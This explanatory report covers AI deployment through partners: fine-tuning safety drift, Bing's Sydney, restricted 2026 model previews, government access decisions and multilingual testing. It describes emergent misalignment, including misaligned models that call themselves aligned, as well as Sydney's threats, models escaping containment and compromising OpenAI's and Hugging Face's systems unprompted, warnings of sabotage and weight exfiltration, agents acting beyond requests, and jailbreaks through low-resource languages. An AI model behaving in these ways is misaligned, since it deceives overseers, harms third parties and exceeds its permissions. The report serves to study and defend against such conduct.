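Further training sometimes makes a model safer. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that one medical family, UltraMedical, was consistently safer than its base models, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs. MedGemma's result depended on the model's size. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* covers 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones, and also found the changes in safety unpredictable. A partner cannot tell from the subject of its data whether its own model will become more or less safe.

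The language used for fine-tuning can also affect safety. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* reports tests of Llama-3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models fine-tuned on harmless data in nine languages. Compliance with unsafe requests rose fourfold in some settings, and the result depended on both the training language and the test language. Scores for general ability did not track these changes. A company preparing a test market therefore can't assume a fine-tuned model is safe because it passed safety tests in English or seems as capable as before.

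According to one explanation summarised in *SafeTune* (2026), a model's safety behaviour depends on a small part of the structure in its weights, and training for other tasks overwrites that part. Other researchers have found that changes to safety and changes to ability cannot be cleanly separated. If they are right, a partner may struggle to preserve the model's safety while training its abilities.

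Training on a narrow set of bad examples can also change behaviour far outside their subject. Betley and colleagues (2025), who named this emergent misalignment, tuned a language model to produce insecure code and found that it then misbehaved on a number of unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from researchers at OpenAI, extends the finding to training on incorrect answers in other subjects, to reinforcement learning and to models without safety training. The researchers compared the models' internal activity before and after tuning and found a pattern that they called a "toxic persona". They could use such patterns to steer a model towards or away from misbehaviour, and could sometimes use the toxic one to detect misbehaviour before it appeared in the model's sampled answers.

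They could also reverse the effect by tuning on a small amount of harmless data, even on an unrelated subject. This can be consistent with the finding that harmless data weaken safety, because the experiments mostly measure different things. Fraser and colleagues counted how often a model complied with unsafe requests, whereas emergent misalignment is bad behaviour that carries over to unrelated questions. A round of training could plausibly reduce one and increase the other.

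Asking a fine-tuned model whether it is aligned is not a reliable test of whether it is. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six kinds of bad data, including risky financial advice and bad medical advice. Some of the resulting models that produced harmful answers described themselves as misaligned, but others identified as aligned AI systems.

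The original model also affects the outcome. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use the internal activity that questions produced in a model before tuning to predict how well the tuned model would score on those questions. If this holds for larger models, a developer could warn its partner about weak points in a checkpoint before the partner trains it.

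A partner is unlikely to train its chatbot on insecure code deliberately, but it could easily train it on old customer-service records that contain years of bad advice. Fraser and colleagues cite earlier work in which even a small percentage of harmful examples in otherwise harmless data made a model less safe.

None of these percentages transfers directly to another product. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) shows that conclusions about the effects of tuning can change with the benchmark and with the evaluator that judges the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which applies one benchmark to eight open-weight models and thirteen training datasets, points out that two models with the same rate of bad answers may be misaligned in entirely different ways. It also measures ability separately, because a model damaged by training may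 answer badly because it is less capable rather than misaligned.

### What Microsoft called Prometheus

Microsoft used the name Prometheus for what it had built around OpenAI's model, though not consistently. At the launch, it described Prometheus as a "collection of capabilities and techniques". About two weeks later, in Microsoft's *Building the New Bing*, Jordi Ribas called it an AI model that combined Bing's search index with OpenAI's GPT models. His account of how it worked fits the launch description better.

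When a user asked a question, a component called Bing Orchestrator generated internal search queries. The system then sent the model the question, the recent conversation, the top search results and the system prompt, which Microsoft called the metaprompt. The model was supposed to base its answer on the search results, a method called grounding. Prometheus added citations and relevant panels from Bing, such as weather or sports scores. When Microsoft's filters flagged a prompt or a reply, Bing could withhold the answer or change the subject.

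The joint red teaming of GPT-4 began in late summer 2022 and tested the model without additional safeguards, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023). Microsoft also tested the finished product by simulating conversations, with a chatbot playing the user and following templates that experts wrote for exchanges that might turn harmful. GPT-4 then labelled the results under guidelines that the team refined until the model's labels largely agreed with people's. Microsoft updated these measurements each time the product changed.

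This is close to what a partner ought to do, yet the hostile conversations still reached the public. Microsoft's listed measures cover jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's rules), harmful content and claims unsupported by the sources. Telling a columnist that his marriage is unhappy doesn't fit very well into any of these categories. Parakhin gave another reason on Twitter. He wrote that his team did set Bing up to break itself, but that the simulated attacker was less creative than real users and too nice by default. A polite tester would rarely start the kind of argument that led to Sydney's hostile replies.

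Parakhin also described the confusion in long conversations more specifically than Microsoft's first report did. The model lost track of who had said what and continued the pattern of the conversation, so if the user had been arguing with it, it kept arguing. Sometimes it predicted the user's next message instead of replying to the last one.

### How much post-training Sydney had

In February 2023, the writer Gwern Branwen proposed that OpenAI had given Microsoft an early snapshot of GPT-4, and that Microsoft had tuned it on sample dialogues without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model based on people's comparisons of its answers. Branwen's argument relied partly on the fact that a base model continues patterns.

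The timing supports Branwen. GPT-4 finished its initial training in August 2022, and OpenAI said it spent six months on post-training before releasing the model in March 2023. Microsoft first saw the model in the summer of 2022, so its early copy is very unlikely to have included most of that work. The warning that OpenAI reportedly gave Microsoft in early 2023 also concerned a version of GPT-4 that still needed more training.

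Branwen's other evidence is more open to interpretation. Sydney repeated itself and drifted further into strange exchanges, whereas ChatGPT tended to return to its usual manner. But training on human feedback does not guarantee good behaviour. OpenAI found that user ratings had helped to make GPT-4o overly flattering. Branwen also noted that Microsoft's early descriptions of its safety work mentioned classifiers and fine-tuning but not RLHF, though public descriptions can leave things out. Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible AI engineering, said that the company was working with OpenAI to improve the model through fine-tuning. On 1 March 2023 Parakhin wrote that a new chatbot style setting used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". Branwen took this as a hint that RLHF was new to Bing, but it could equally mean that Bing had used it all along.

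The main evidence that Microsoft did use RLHF is Charles Duhigg's account in the New Yorker, published after Sam Altman's dismissal in November 2023. Duhigg reported that hundreds of workers put questions to Microsoft's version of GPT-4 and chose the better of two answers. Branwen objected that Duhigg relied heavily on people at Microsoft, and that they may have been describing work done after Sydney's outbursts. The second objection is stronger, because Bing kept changing after February and the account does not clearly date the training.

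Branwen also raised the possibility that Microsoft received a model with some human-feedback training and then weakened the effect of that training by tuning the model on dialogues. The later studies of fine-tuning make this more plausible than it may have seemed in 2023.

Bing probably launched on a version of GPT-4 with much less post-training than the one OpenAI released in March. The dates and the reported warning support this, regardless of anyone's impression of Sydney's character. It is less certain that Microsoft used no human-feedback training before the launch. Records of the checkpoint Microsoft received and how it changed that checkpoint could settle this.

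On either account, OpenAI's results for its finished assistant would not have applied to Bing, but the remedy would have been different. If Microsoft started from an unfinished checkpoint, it could have waited for a later one. If its own tuning caused the problems, it needed to compare the model before and after tuning.

A finished assistant hosted by OpenAI might have spared Bing's users the worst of Sydney's behavior, but in February 2023 Microsoft would have had to either delay the launch or use the weaker model behind ChatGPT. Microsoft badly wanted to launch soon and to use GPT-4, which it regarded as a large advance over that model.

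### Apple's use of Google's Gemini models

Apple's arrangement with Google does not fit neatly into any of the four forms. In a joint statement that Google (2026) published on 12 January, the companies announced a multi-year collaboration. The next Apple Foundation Models, which power Siri and other features, would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". In June Apple introduced five of these models and said it had custom-built them with Google.

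Amar Subramanya, an Apple executive, gave the most specific account of Google's contribution. In MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026), he says that Apple trained four of the models on proprietary data with reinforcement learning and "refined" them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models". Engineers call this distillation. In its pure form, the partner gets only answers to train its own model on, without a copy of the weights or access to a finished assistant for its product.

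That may not be the whole arrangement. Apple also wrote that all its models "shared a common initial foundation" before they specialised, but did not identify it. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* describes the Gemini models involved as unspecified. Neither company said in their announcements whether Apple had received any Gemini weights.

The companies have been clearer about where the models run. Two run on Apple's devices and two on servers with Apple's own chips. The fifth and most capable, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres. Apple says in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it keeps complete control of the software even there, and that its devices will trust only software it has approved cryptographically. Google could presumably shut down its machines, but that would stop only the fifth model.

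Apple says that its servers never store users' data or share it with anyone, including Apple itself. This is good for privacy, but neither Apple nor Google can then look for faults in recorded conversations, so they depend more on tests before release and on users who report problems.

Apple has published much more about the quality of its models than about their safety. Human graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud to its 2025 predecessor on 64.7% of general text prompts and preferred the predecessor on 8.7%. For safety, Apple describes methods including post-training in several languages, separate guardrail models for particular languages and red teaming with native speakers. It reports "significant progress" but gives no safety scores. It promised updated evaluations in a technical report. Apple also doesn't say in the announcements whether Google tested the finished models. A model trained on Gemini's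 answers may learn some of Gemini's refusals, but Google's tests of Gemini can't show how many.

### Tests to repeat on the finished product

A partner can use the developer's results to decide where to look for trouble. It then needs results for the product as customers will use it, with its system prompt, filters, search and tools all in place. Which tests it should repeat depends on what it changed:

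| What the partner changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Training | Refusals of unsafe requests, on more than one benchmark and over repeated runs; ordinary questions outside the product's subject; general ability |
| System prompt or filters | Unsafe requests, and harmless requests that resemble them |
| Search results or documents | Answers when the retrieved text is false, hostile or about the chatbot itself |
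| Tools | Whether the model takes harmful actions or actions nobody asked for |
| Language | All the relevant tests in each language of the launch |
| Length of conversation | Arguments, insults and changes of subject, up to the longest session the product allows |

Text about the chatbot itself is worth testing. Once people had published Sydney's oddest conversations, Bing could find them on the web and draw on them when a user asked about Sydney.

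The partner should also run the same tests on the model as it arrived, because otherwise each company can blame the other's work for a failure. If the original passes and the finished product fails, something the partner added probably caused the failure, although it may have exposed a weakness that was already in the model.

Repeating every test after every change would be slow, and Microsoft was changing Bing daily during its preview. Automatic tests can run each time, even when the only change is the developer's update to a hosted model. Long conversations with human testers take more effort, so a partner might save them for a new checkpoint, another round of training or a higher limit on turns.

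## Approving a first stage and choosing partner organisations

After a model is tested, someone has to decide whether outsiders may use it. Microsoft apparently gave users in India access to GPT-4 before the joint safety board had made its decision. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began several releases more cautiously by giving new models to small groups of organisations, and the US government influenced some of the choices of organisation.

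### What an approval has to settle

An approval needs to identify the exact version, including the safeguards around the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), on 9 June 2026 the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners received it. An approval for "the new model" could have allowed either product to be released to anyone. For a partner's chatbot, the approval should also specify the system prompt, search and tools.

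The approval should describe the permitted users in a way the company can check and enforce through its accounts, such as "security staff at these 20 organisations" rather than "responsible users". Three days after that release, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep both models from foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

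Whoever approves the stage should set the evidence requirements before seeing the results. Otherwise, people who want to launch can usually find a reason to dismiss a bad result. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), its safety report on that model family, separates two useful kinds of evidence. OpenAI tested for disallowed content with the system-level safeguards switched off, to see how the models themselves behaved, and also had experts and automated systems attack the safeguards. A partner that plans to replace the developer's filters with its own needs the results from the tests without safeguards.

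Somebody must also be able to refuse approval. In a partnership, this means at least one named person at the developer, who is responsible for the model, and one at the partner, who is responsible for the product. Neither person's bonus should depend on the launch date. A safety group that can only advise does not fill this role, however expert its members are.

Finally, the approval should expire. The model behind Microsoft's chatbot changed during the tests in India, so permission for the original version would not have settled whether Microsoft could use GPT-4. The approval should specify an end date, the findings that would stop the stage early and the results that would justify widening it.

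For the test in India, an approval might have covered one checkpoint of GPT-4 with one system prompt, for up to 5,000 users over four weeks. It might have required a signature from each company and 200 long, hostile test conversations in which the chatbot made no threats or insults. Two credible complaints of abuse would have paused the test, and Gupta's would have counted as one. A new checkpoint would have needed a new approval. These numbers are illustrative, but an approval like this fits on one page.

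### Why a test needs approval too

An abusive reply is just as unpleasant when the company calls the product a test. It may be harder to deal with if the company hasn't announced the test, because users may not know they are in one.

How much protection a small test offers depends on the fault. A chatbot that insults people can directly upset at most 100 people in a test with 100 users. But if a model can help someone break into a hospital's computers, one malicious user is enough for an attack, so it matters much more who the 100 users are. This is largely why developers chose organisations they trusted for the limited previews of 2026.

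Serious harm can also occur before a model has any outside users. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company had reduced the models' safeguards to test their full abilities. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, as well as systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it.

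METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had warned of similar risks in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). It argued that models in internal use might sabotage research or copy their own weights out of the company, and that tests just before a public launch would come too late to catch this. It also objected that developers who work in secret impose risks on the public without its knowledge or consent, which applies equally to an unannounced public test.

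The level of review should match the change being tested. Showing a new system prompt to 1% of the users of an approved model might need only a short check by one person, but a new model, or a new group of people outside the company, should need full approval. This addresses the main argument against approving every test, which is that it would slow companies down and they might respond by running fewer small tests before large launches.

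The rule also has to state that it covers tests. The risk assessments in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, apply to models that the company has "deployed externally", and in some cases to internal use. A team in a hurry could persuade itself that a four-week experiment is not a deployment. That would be harder to argue if the rule applied as soon as anyone outside the company could use the model.

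### Three limited previews in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release. According to Willison's (2026) summary, the company reasoned that the model was so good at security research that the software industry needed time to prepare. Anthropic also expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people not committed to using them safely.

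Instead, Anthropic offered the model to defenders. Its programme page, *Project Glasswing*, names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that it chose partners whose software could cause catastrophic harm if successfully attacked. Anthropic estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included industries that the original one had largely missed, such as power, water and healthcare. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

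Anthropic reported that the original partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity software flaws. This is good evidence that the model was useful to defenders, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic could safely give access to four times as many organisations. The announcement includes no figures on attempted misuse.

In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that a general release of Mythos-level abilities would need safeguards that, as far as it knew, no developer had yet built. It released Fable 5 to the public a week later. The release was largely consistent with that statement, because Fable 5 did not give everyone the hacking abilities of Mythos. Its classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange, blocked dangerous requests along with many harmless ones. Anthropic still lacked a safeguard precise enough to stop attackers while letting defenders work, so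 it gave the public most of the model's abilities and reserved the most sensitive ones for its partners.

The evidence for releasing Fable 5 was more relevant to safety than the count of software flaws. Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden behaviour, but Anthropic expected that someone would probably find one eventually.

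OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 was much shorter. It began on 26 June with "a small group of trusted partners", at the government's request, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The Associated Press reported that there were roughly 20 partners and that OpenAI had not named them (O'Brien, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI proposed names and the government gave feedback.

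OpenAI also had its own reason for caution. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol, the largest of the three models, found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack. It did not produce a complete working attack by itself, so OpenAI placed it below Critical, the highest risk level in its framework. But OpenAI acknowledged that such thresholds can't cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

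OpenAI wanted the preview to show whether its safeguards prevented misuse and whether legitimate users could still get their work done. Twenty organisations can probably test the effect on legitimate users quite well, since programmers soon notice when a filter keeps blocking ordinary work. They are less likely to show whether the safeguards prevent misuse, because OpenAI chose them for being trustworthy.

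By early July OpenAI was extending the preview to other countries, according to Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*. OpenAI launched the models publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. During the preview, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the models further. OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer CAISI's questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Neither OpenAI's preview announcement nor Axios's report states what result would have delayed the launch.

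| Preview | Main reason | Partners | How they were selected | How access widened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Give defenders a head start | About 50, then about 200 | Anthropic, by the damage an attack on their software could do | More partners in June; a safeguarded successor for the public a week later |
| Claude Mythos 5, June | Same abilities, with fewer safeguards than Fable 5 | A small group | Anthropic; after the suspension, with US government approval | Some US organisations first, with wider access to follow |
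| GPT-5.6, June | Government request, and uncertainty about cyber risk | About 20 at first | OpenAI, with government feedback | More partners, then everyone after 13 days |

Anthropic has since opened part of the selection to applications, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes verification programmes through which security teams and life scientists can apply to use the company's most capable models. The general version, Fable 5.2, is again the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. Anthropic has therefore made limited access a lasting arrangement for certain abilities, whereas OpenAI used the GPT-5.6 preview as a short step before launch. The difference is partly one of degree, because OpenAI also planned to reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity and biological abilities for trusted defenders after that launch.

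### The US government's part

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before a wider release. The framework was not ready when OpenAI wanted to release GPT-5.6, so the company and the government improvised.

The government treated Anthropic differently. Its order of 12 June reached the company at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. According to Anthropic, the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees, and gave no details of the security concern.

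The concern came from a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's cloud providers and a Glasswing partner. They had found prompts that made Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its small model Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's work and told reporters he saw no risk beyond those of other public models.

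Mythos 5 returned to a set of US organisations on 26 June. Four days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 came back on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that the company had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks", according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*.

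The government let Mythos 5 return before Fable 5, even though Mythos 5 was less restricted. Mythos 5 went only to a few organisations whose identity the government knew, while anybody could sign up for Fable 5, so the government evidently found known users more reassuring than strong filters.

Its case for intervening was that criminals or hostile states might acquire advanced hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that officials feared people could circumvent the models' guardrails. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, pointed out that Anthropic itself had warned how dangerous such abilities could be. There is also a reasonable general argument for outside control. A developer may be too willing to risk a serious attack because it loses money while it waits, and withdrawing the model afterwards doesn't undo the attack.

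OpenAI objected that this kind of access process "keeps the best tools from users", including the security staff who need them. It accepted the preview as a short-term step towards a wider release but did not want the arrangement to become the default. Anthropic agrees that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the law to set out a transparent process based on technical facts.

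Others objected to the lack of rules. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the result "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan complained that officials were deciding, company by company, who got the newest model. Roytburg and Nolan report that critics worried a company left off the list would have no published criteria to meet and no way to appeal.

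After Axios reported that OpenAI had approval to launch, a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the executive order bars compulsory licensing. That may describe the law correctly. But two weeks before the GPT-5.6 preview, the Commerce Department had forced OpenAI's main rival to take two models offline, so OpenAI would have had good reason to treat a request from the same administration as more than a suggestion.

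Government testing is easier to justify than government selection of customers. CAISI's tests can be a useful check on a developer that wants to launch, and both companies have supported more such testing. Anthropic promised government evaluators early access to major new models and their safeguards, along with help from its staff. OpenAI called in October for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release. Choosing customers one at a time requires different judgements, and the public cannot tell whether officials are making them on security grounds. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. A company could hardly know in advance whether it met that standard.

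### OpenAI's reviews and outside evaluators

OpenAI's process for approving a release starts with how dangerous the model's abilities are. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* requires a model at the High level to have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before deployment. A model at the Critical level needs such safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, its later model Astra was the first to reach Critical for cybersecurity.

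Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. A committee of the board oversees these decisions. The people who know most about the risk therefore can't block a release. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares AI companies' safety practices, recommends that OpenAI remove the leadership's power to override the group. OpenAI could reply that executives are accountable for the whole company and have to weigh more than safety. A compromise would be to let executives overrule the group only if they give the board a written reason before the launch.

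OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a broader process. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a review before each move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI trains models without live internet access, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Before and during internal deployment, the company tests how the model behaves and monitors its use. In external deployment, it has to protect, on a much larger scale, against misuse by customers as well as misbehaviour by the model.

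The incident at Hugging Face was one reason for these changes. It showed that isolated computer systems were not enough to contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models and every internal use that involves tools. The review before staff use also partly meets another recommendation from the Future of Life Institute, which urged OpenAI in July to assess the risks of broad internal use before allowing it.

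A preview with 20 partners and a launch to everyone both count as external deployment, but each should have its own review, because the main reason for a preview is to learn something that might change the launch decision.

OpenAI also wants more rigorous evidence in these reviews. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any major reinforcement learning run continues, but it describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because new abilities can emerge that developers do not yet understand well. Even a rough safety case would help for a first stage with partners, because the company would have to state why it believes these particular users can have this version safely,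 and a reviewer could then challenge the weakest step in the argument.

Outside evaluators can provide some of that criticism. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to examine its models' behaviour, its safeguards and its monitoring. The evaluators work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Sam Altman had promised outside researchers.

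These evaluators assess OpenAI's work, but the company decides when to release. They are most useful if they see the evidence before the company decides and if the decision-makers have to answer their objections in writing. For a partner release, they would also need access to the partner's product, which the developer may have no right to grant.

### Leaks, unfair advantage and unrepresentative users

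Every new partner gives outsiders another possible way to reach a restricted model. An attacker might steal a password from a partner's employee, or a contractor might share an account. Each company that hosts the model must also keep access secure. Partners could use Mythos Preview through Anthropic's own service or through cloud platforms run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

The risk of unauthorized access grows quickly with the number of partners. Suppose each partner independently has a 1% chance of letting an outsider in during the preview. The chance that at least one does so is about 39% with 50 partners and about 87% with 200. The real figures may be much lower, but a developer that quadruples its list should expect a noticeably higher risk, even if every new partner is as careful as the old ones.

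Under hosted access, the developer can at least close a stolen account. It can also set security requirements, as Anthropic did for its new partners, and keep records to check for suspicious use. By default, Anthropic retains data from Mythos models for 30 days. Until it can offer monitoring that runs on records in the customer's own systems, it lets some existing security customers keep an arrangement under which it stores none of their data. This is understandable for companies with secrets to protect, but it makes a leak through one of them harder to investigate.

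Usage records can show that an account did something strange, but not necessarily who was using it. A partner should therefore keep a current list of the people with access, apply the same rules to its contractors and report a suspected leak immediately. It also has to protect what it finds with the model, because a list of unpatched flaws would be valuable even to an attacker without access to the model.

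A second objection is that starting with partners favours large companies. The Glasswing launch list includes some of the richest firms in the world, several of which compete with Anthropic in AI. Early access lets them fix their software before smaller rivals can, and attackers may then target those rivals instead.

Anthropic's best answer is that it chose organisations whose software many others depend on. When Linux's maintainers fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations, and its later verification programmes let others apply. This is a fairly good answer for a programme restricted to defensive work.

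It is less convincing for GPT-5.6, which the chosen companies could also use for ordinary commercial work. The preview lasted only 13 days, so any advantage was probably small. But because OpenAI had not named the customers, outsiders could not check who benefited. Publishing the selection criteria and the names, except where a name would create a security risk, would address much of the complaint. Setting a fixed end date would also address much of it.

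Location also affected who had access. The organisations that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June were all in the United States, and four days later Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners in the country and abroad. A hospital or power company that relies on a restricted model for its security work should plan for suddenly losing access.

The remaining problem is that partners use a model differently from the public. OpenAI offered the GPT-5.6 preview through its interface for software developers and its coding tool Codex, and kept the models out of ChatGPT until the launch. This was a good way to observe one known problem. In coding tasks, GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions users had not asked for, though it still did so rarely. But OpenAI could learn almost nothing from the preview about ordinary conversations in ChatGPT.

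OpenAI partly filled this gap with what it calls deployment simulation. It took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 from users who had allowed this use of their data, removed the final reply from each and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one. An automated system then labelled the replies. OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns with Sol would break its harassment policy. It also predicted that the share of replies with disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%, and that bad replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. When OpenAI used the method to reproduce known rates for GPT-5.5, the typical estimate was off by a factor of about 1.2.

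This simulation is much closer to public use than a preview with 20 companies, and no user receives the bad replies. But replacing only the last reply could hide a fault like Sydney's, which grew worse as the chatbot's own hostile replies accumulated. An earlier model wrote all the previous replies in the simulation, and if they are polite, the new model may continue politely.

OpenAI also runs tests in which a simulated user talks with the new model over many turns about subjects such as self-harm, so the conversation can deteriorate as it goes on. The usefulness of these tests depends on how realistic the simulated user is, and realism was a weakness of Microsoft's tests before Bing's launch. A partner with a new product has no past conversations of its own to replay, so it may have to let some members of the public use the chatbot before it can find out how they will treat it.

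## Testing on the public of one country

A company that releases an unfinished chatbot in one country gets a less representative group of users than if it picked them at random, but the test is simpler to run. The company deals with one legal system, supports fewer languages and may need only one team to answer complaints. However, people in that country take on the product's risks before anyone else does. Whether that is fair depends mostly on what the company tells them and whether it acts on what it learns.

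### How companies choose a test market

Users in the test country have to generate enough conversations for the company to learn from, but not more than it can run and monitor. In a very large country such as India, the company may admit only some users. A team that works in English can more easily read complaints from a country where many people use English online. If the company wants to learn what people will pay, it needs a country with incomes and payment systems like those in the markets it hopes to serve later.

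Testing far from the company's main rivals and the American technology press may give competitors less warning, and an embarrassing fault may do less damage to the brand. But the company also loses one way of learning about faults, because journalists and well-known users expose them, as Roose did with Bing's hostility.

A company may rule out a country where approval would take longer than the test itself, and may favor one that requires no approval.

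In August 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go, a cheaper subscription, in India only. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that users had been asking for a more affordable plan and that OpenAI would "learn from feedback before expanding to other countries", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Go plan arrives in India only for under $5*. India was already OpenAI's second-largest market. The plan cost 399 rupees a month and allowed ten times as many messages as the free version. TelecomTalk reports that OpenAI also began to show its Indian prices in rupees and to accept UPI, India's instant payment system. In October, the company announced a free year of Go for Indian users. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Giving Away Year of Free ChatGPT to Lure More India Users* (2025) describes the offer as a bid for a market of 1.4 billion people.

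That November, OpenAI piloted group chats, in which several people share a conversation with ChatGPT, in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) says that early feedback would inform how the company expanded the feature, but does not say why it chose those four places. A week later, OpenAI called the feedback positive and began expanding the feature worldwide. That is enough time to find out whether people like a feature, but probably too little to learn much about how groups might misuse it.

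In July 2026, Spotify began testing a chatbot that controls playback and discusses the user's listening history. It limited the test to adult, English-language Premium subscribers in the United States, Ireland and Sweden (Siddiqui, 2026, *Spotify is putting a conversational chatbot right inside its app*). Because of the language limit, testing in Sweden can't give Spotify much evidence about how the chatbot works in Swedish.

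Both companies announced these launches, so users could find out that they were trying something new. But neither company was testing an unfinished frontier model, and ChatGPT Go mainly tested price and demand. These cases are therefore better examples of how to announce a regional launch than of how to run a risky one.

### What a company can learn about other countries

If a fault appears in the test market, the company should look for it everywhere. Nothing about Sydney's hostile replies to Gupta, for example, was specific to India. Broken buttons and slow servers will probably appear in other markets too.

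A good result in one country carries over less well to others, partly because laws differ. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Canada's AI safety institute ran into this when it tested models in Cantonese. The evaluators judged the answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt meant to test for misuse involved T. S. Eliot's poem "The Waste Land", but Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was no longer improper there. It would still be improper in much of Europe, where copyright lasts for 70 years after an author's death.

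In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models also tended to avoid direct refusals, which would seem impolite. A monitoring system that counts refusals by looking for phrases like "I can't help with that" could work well in an English-speaking test market but miscount badly in Japan.

### Safety tests across languages

Safety training often works less well outside English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews two early results. In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe requests into low-resource languages, which have little text available for training models, and the share that got past GPT-4's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%. In 2024 Deng and colleagues found that requests in low-resource languages were about three times as likely as those in high-resource languages to draw harmful answers, even when users weren't trying to trick the model. The second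 result is more relevant to a test market because most users there won't be attackers.

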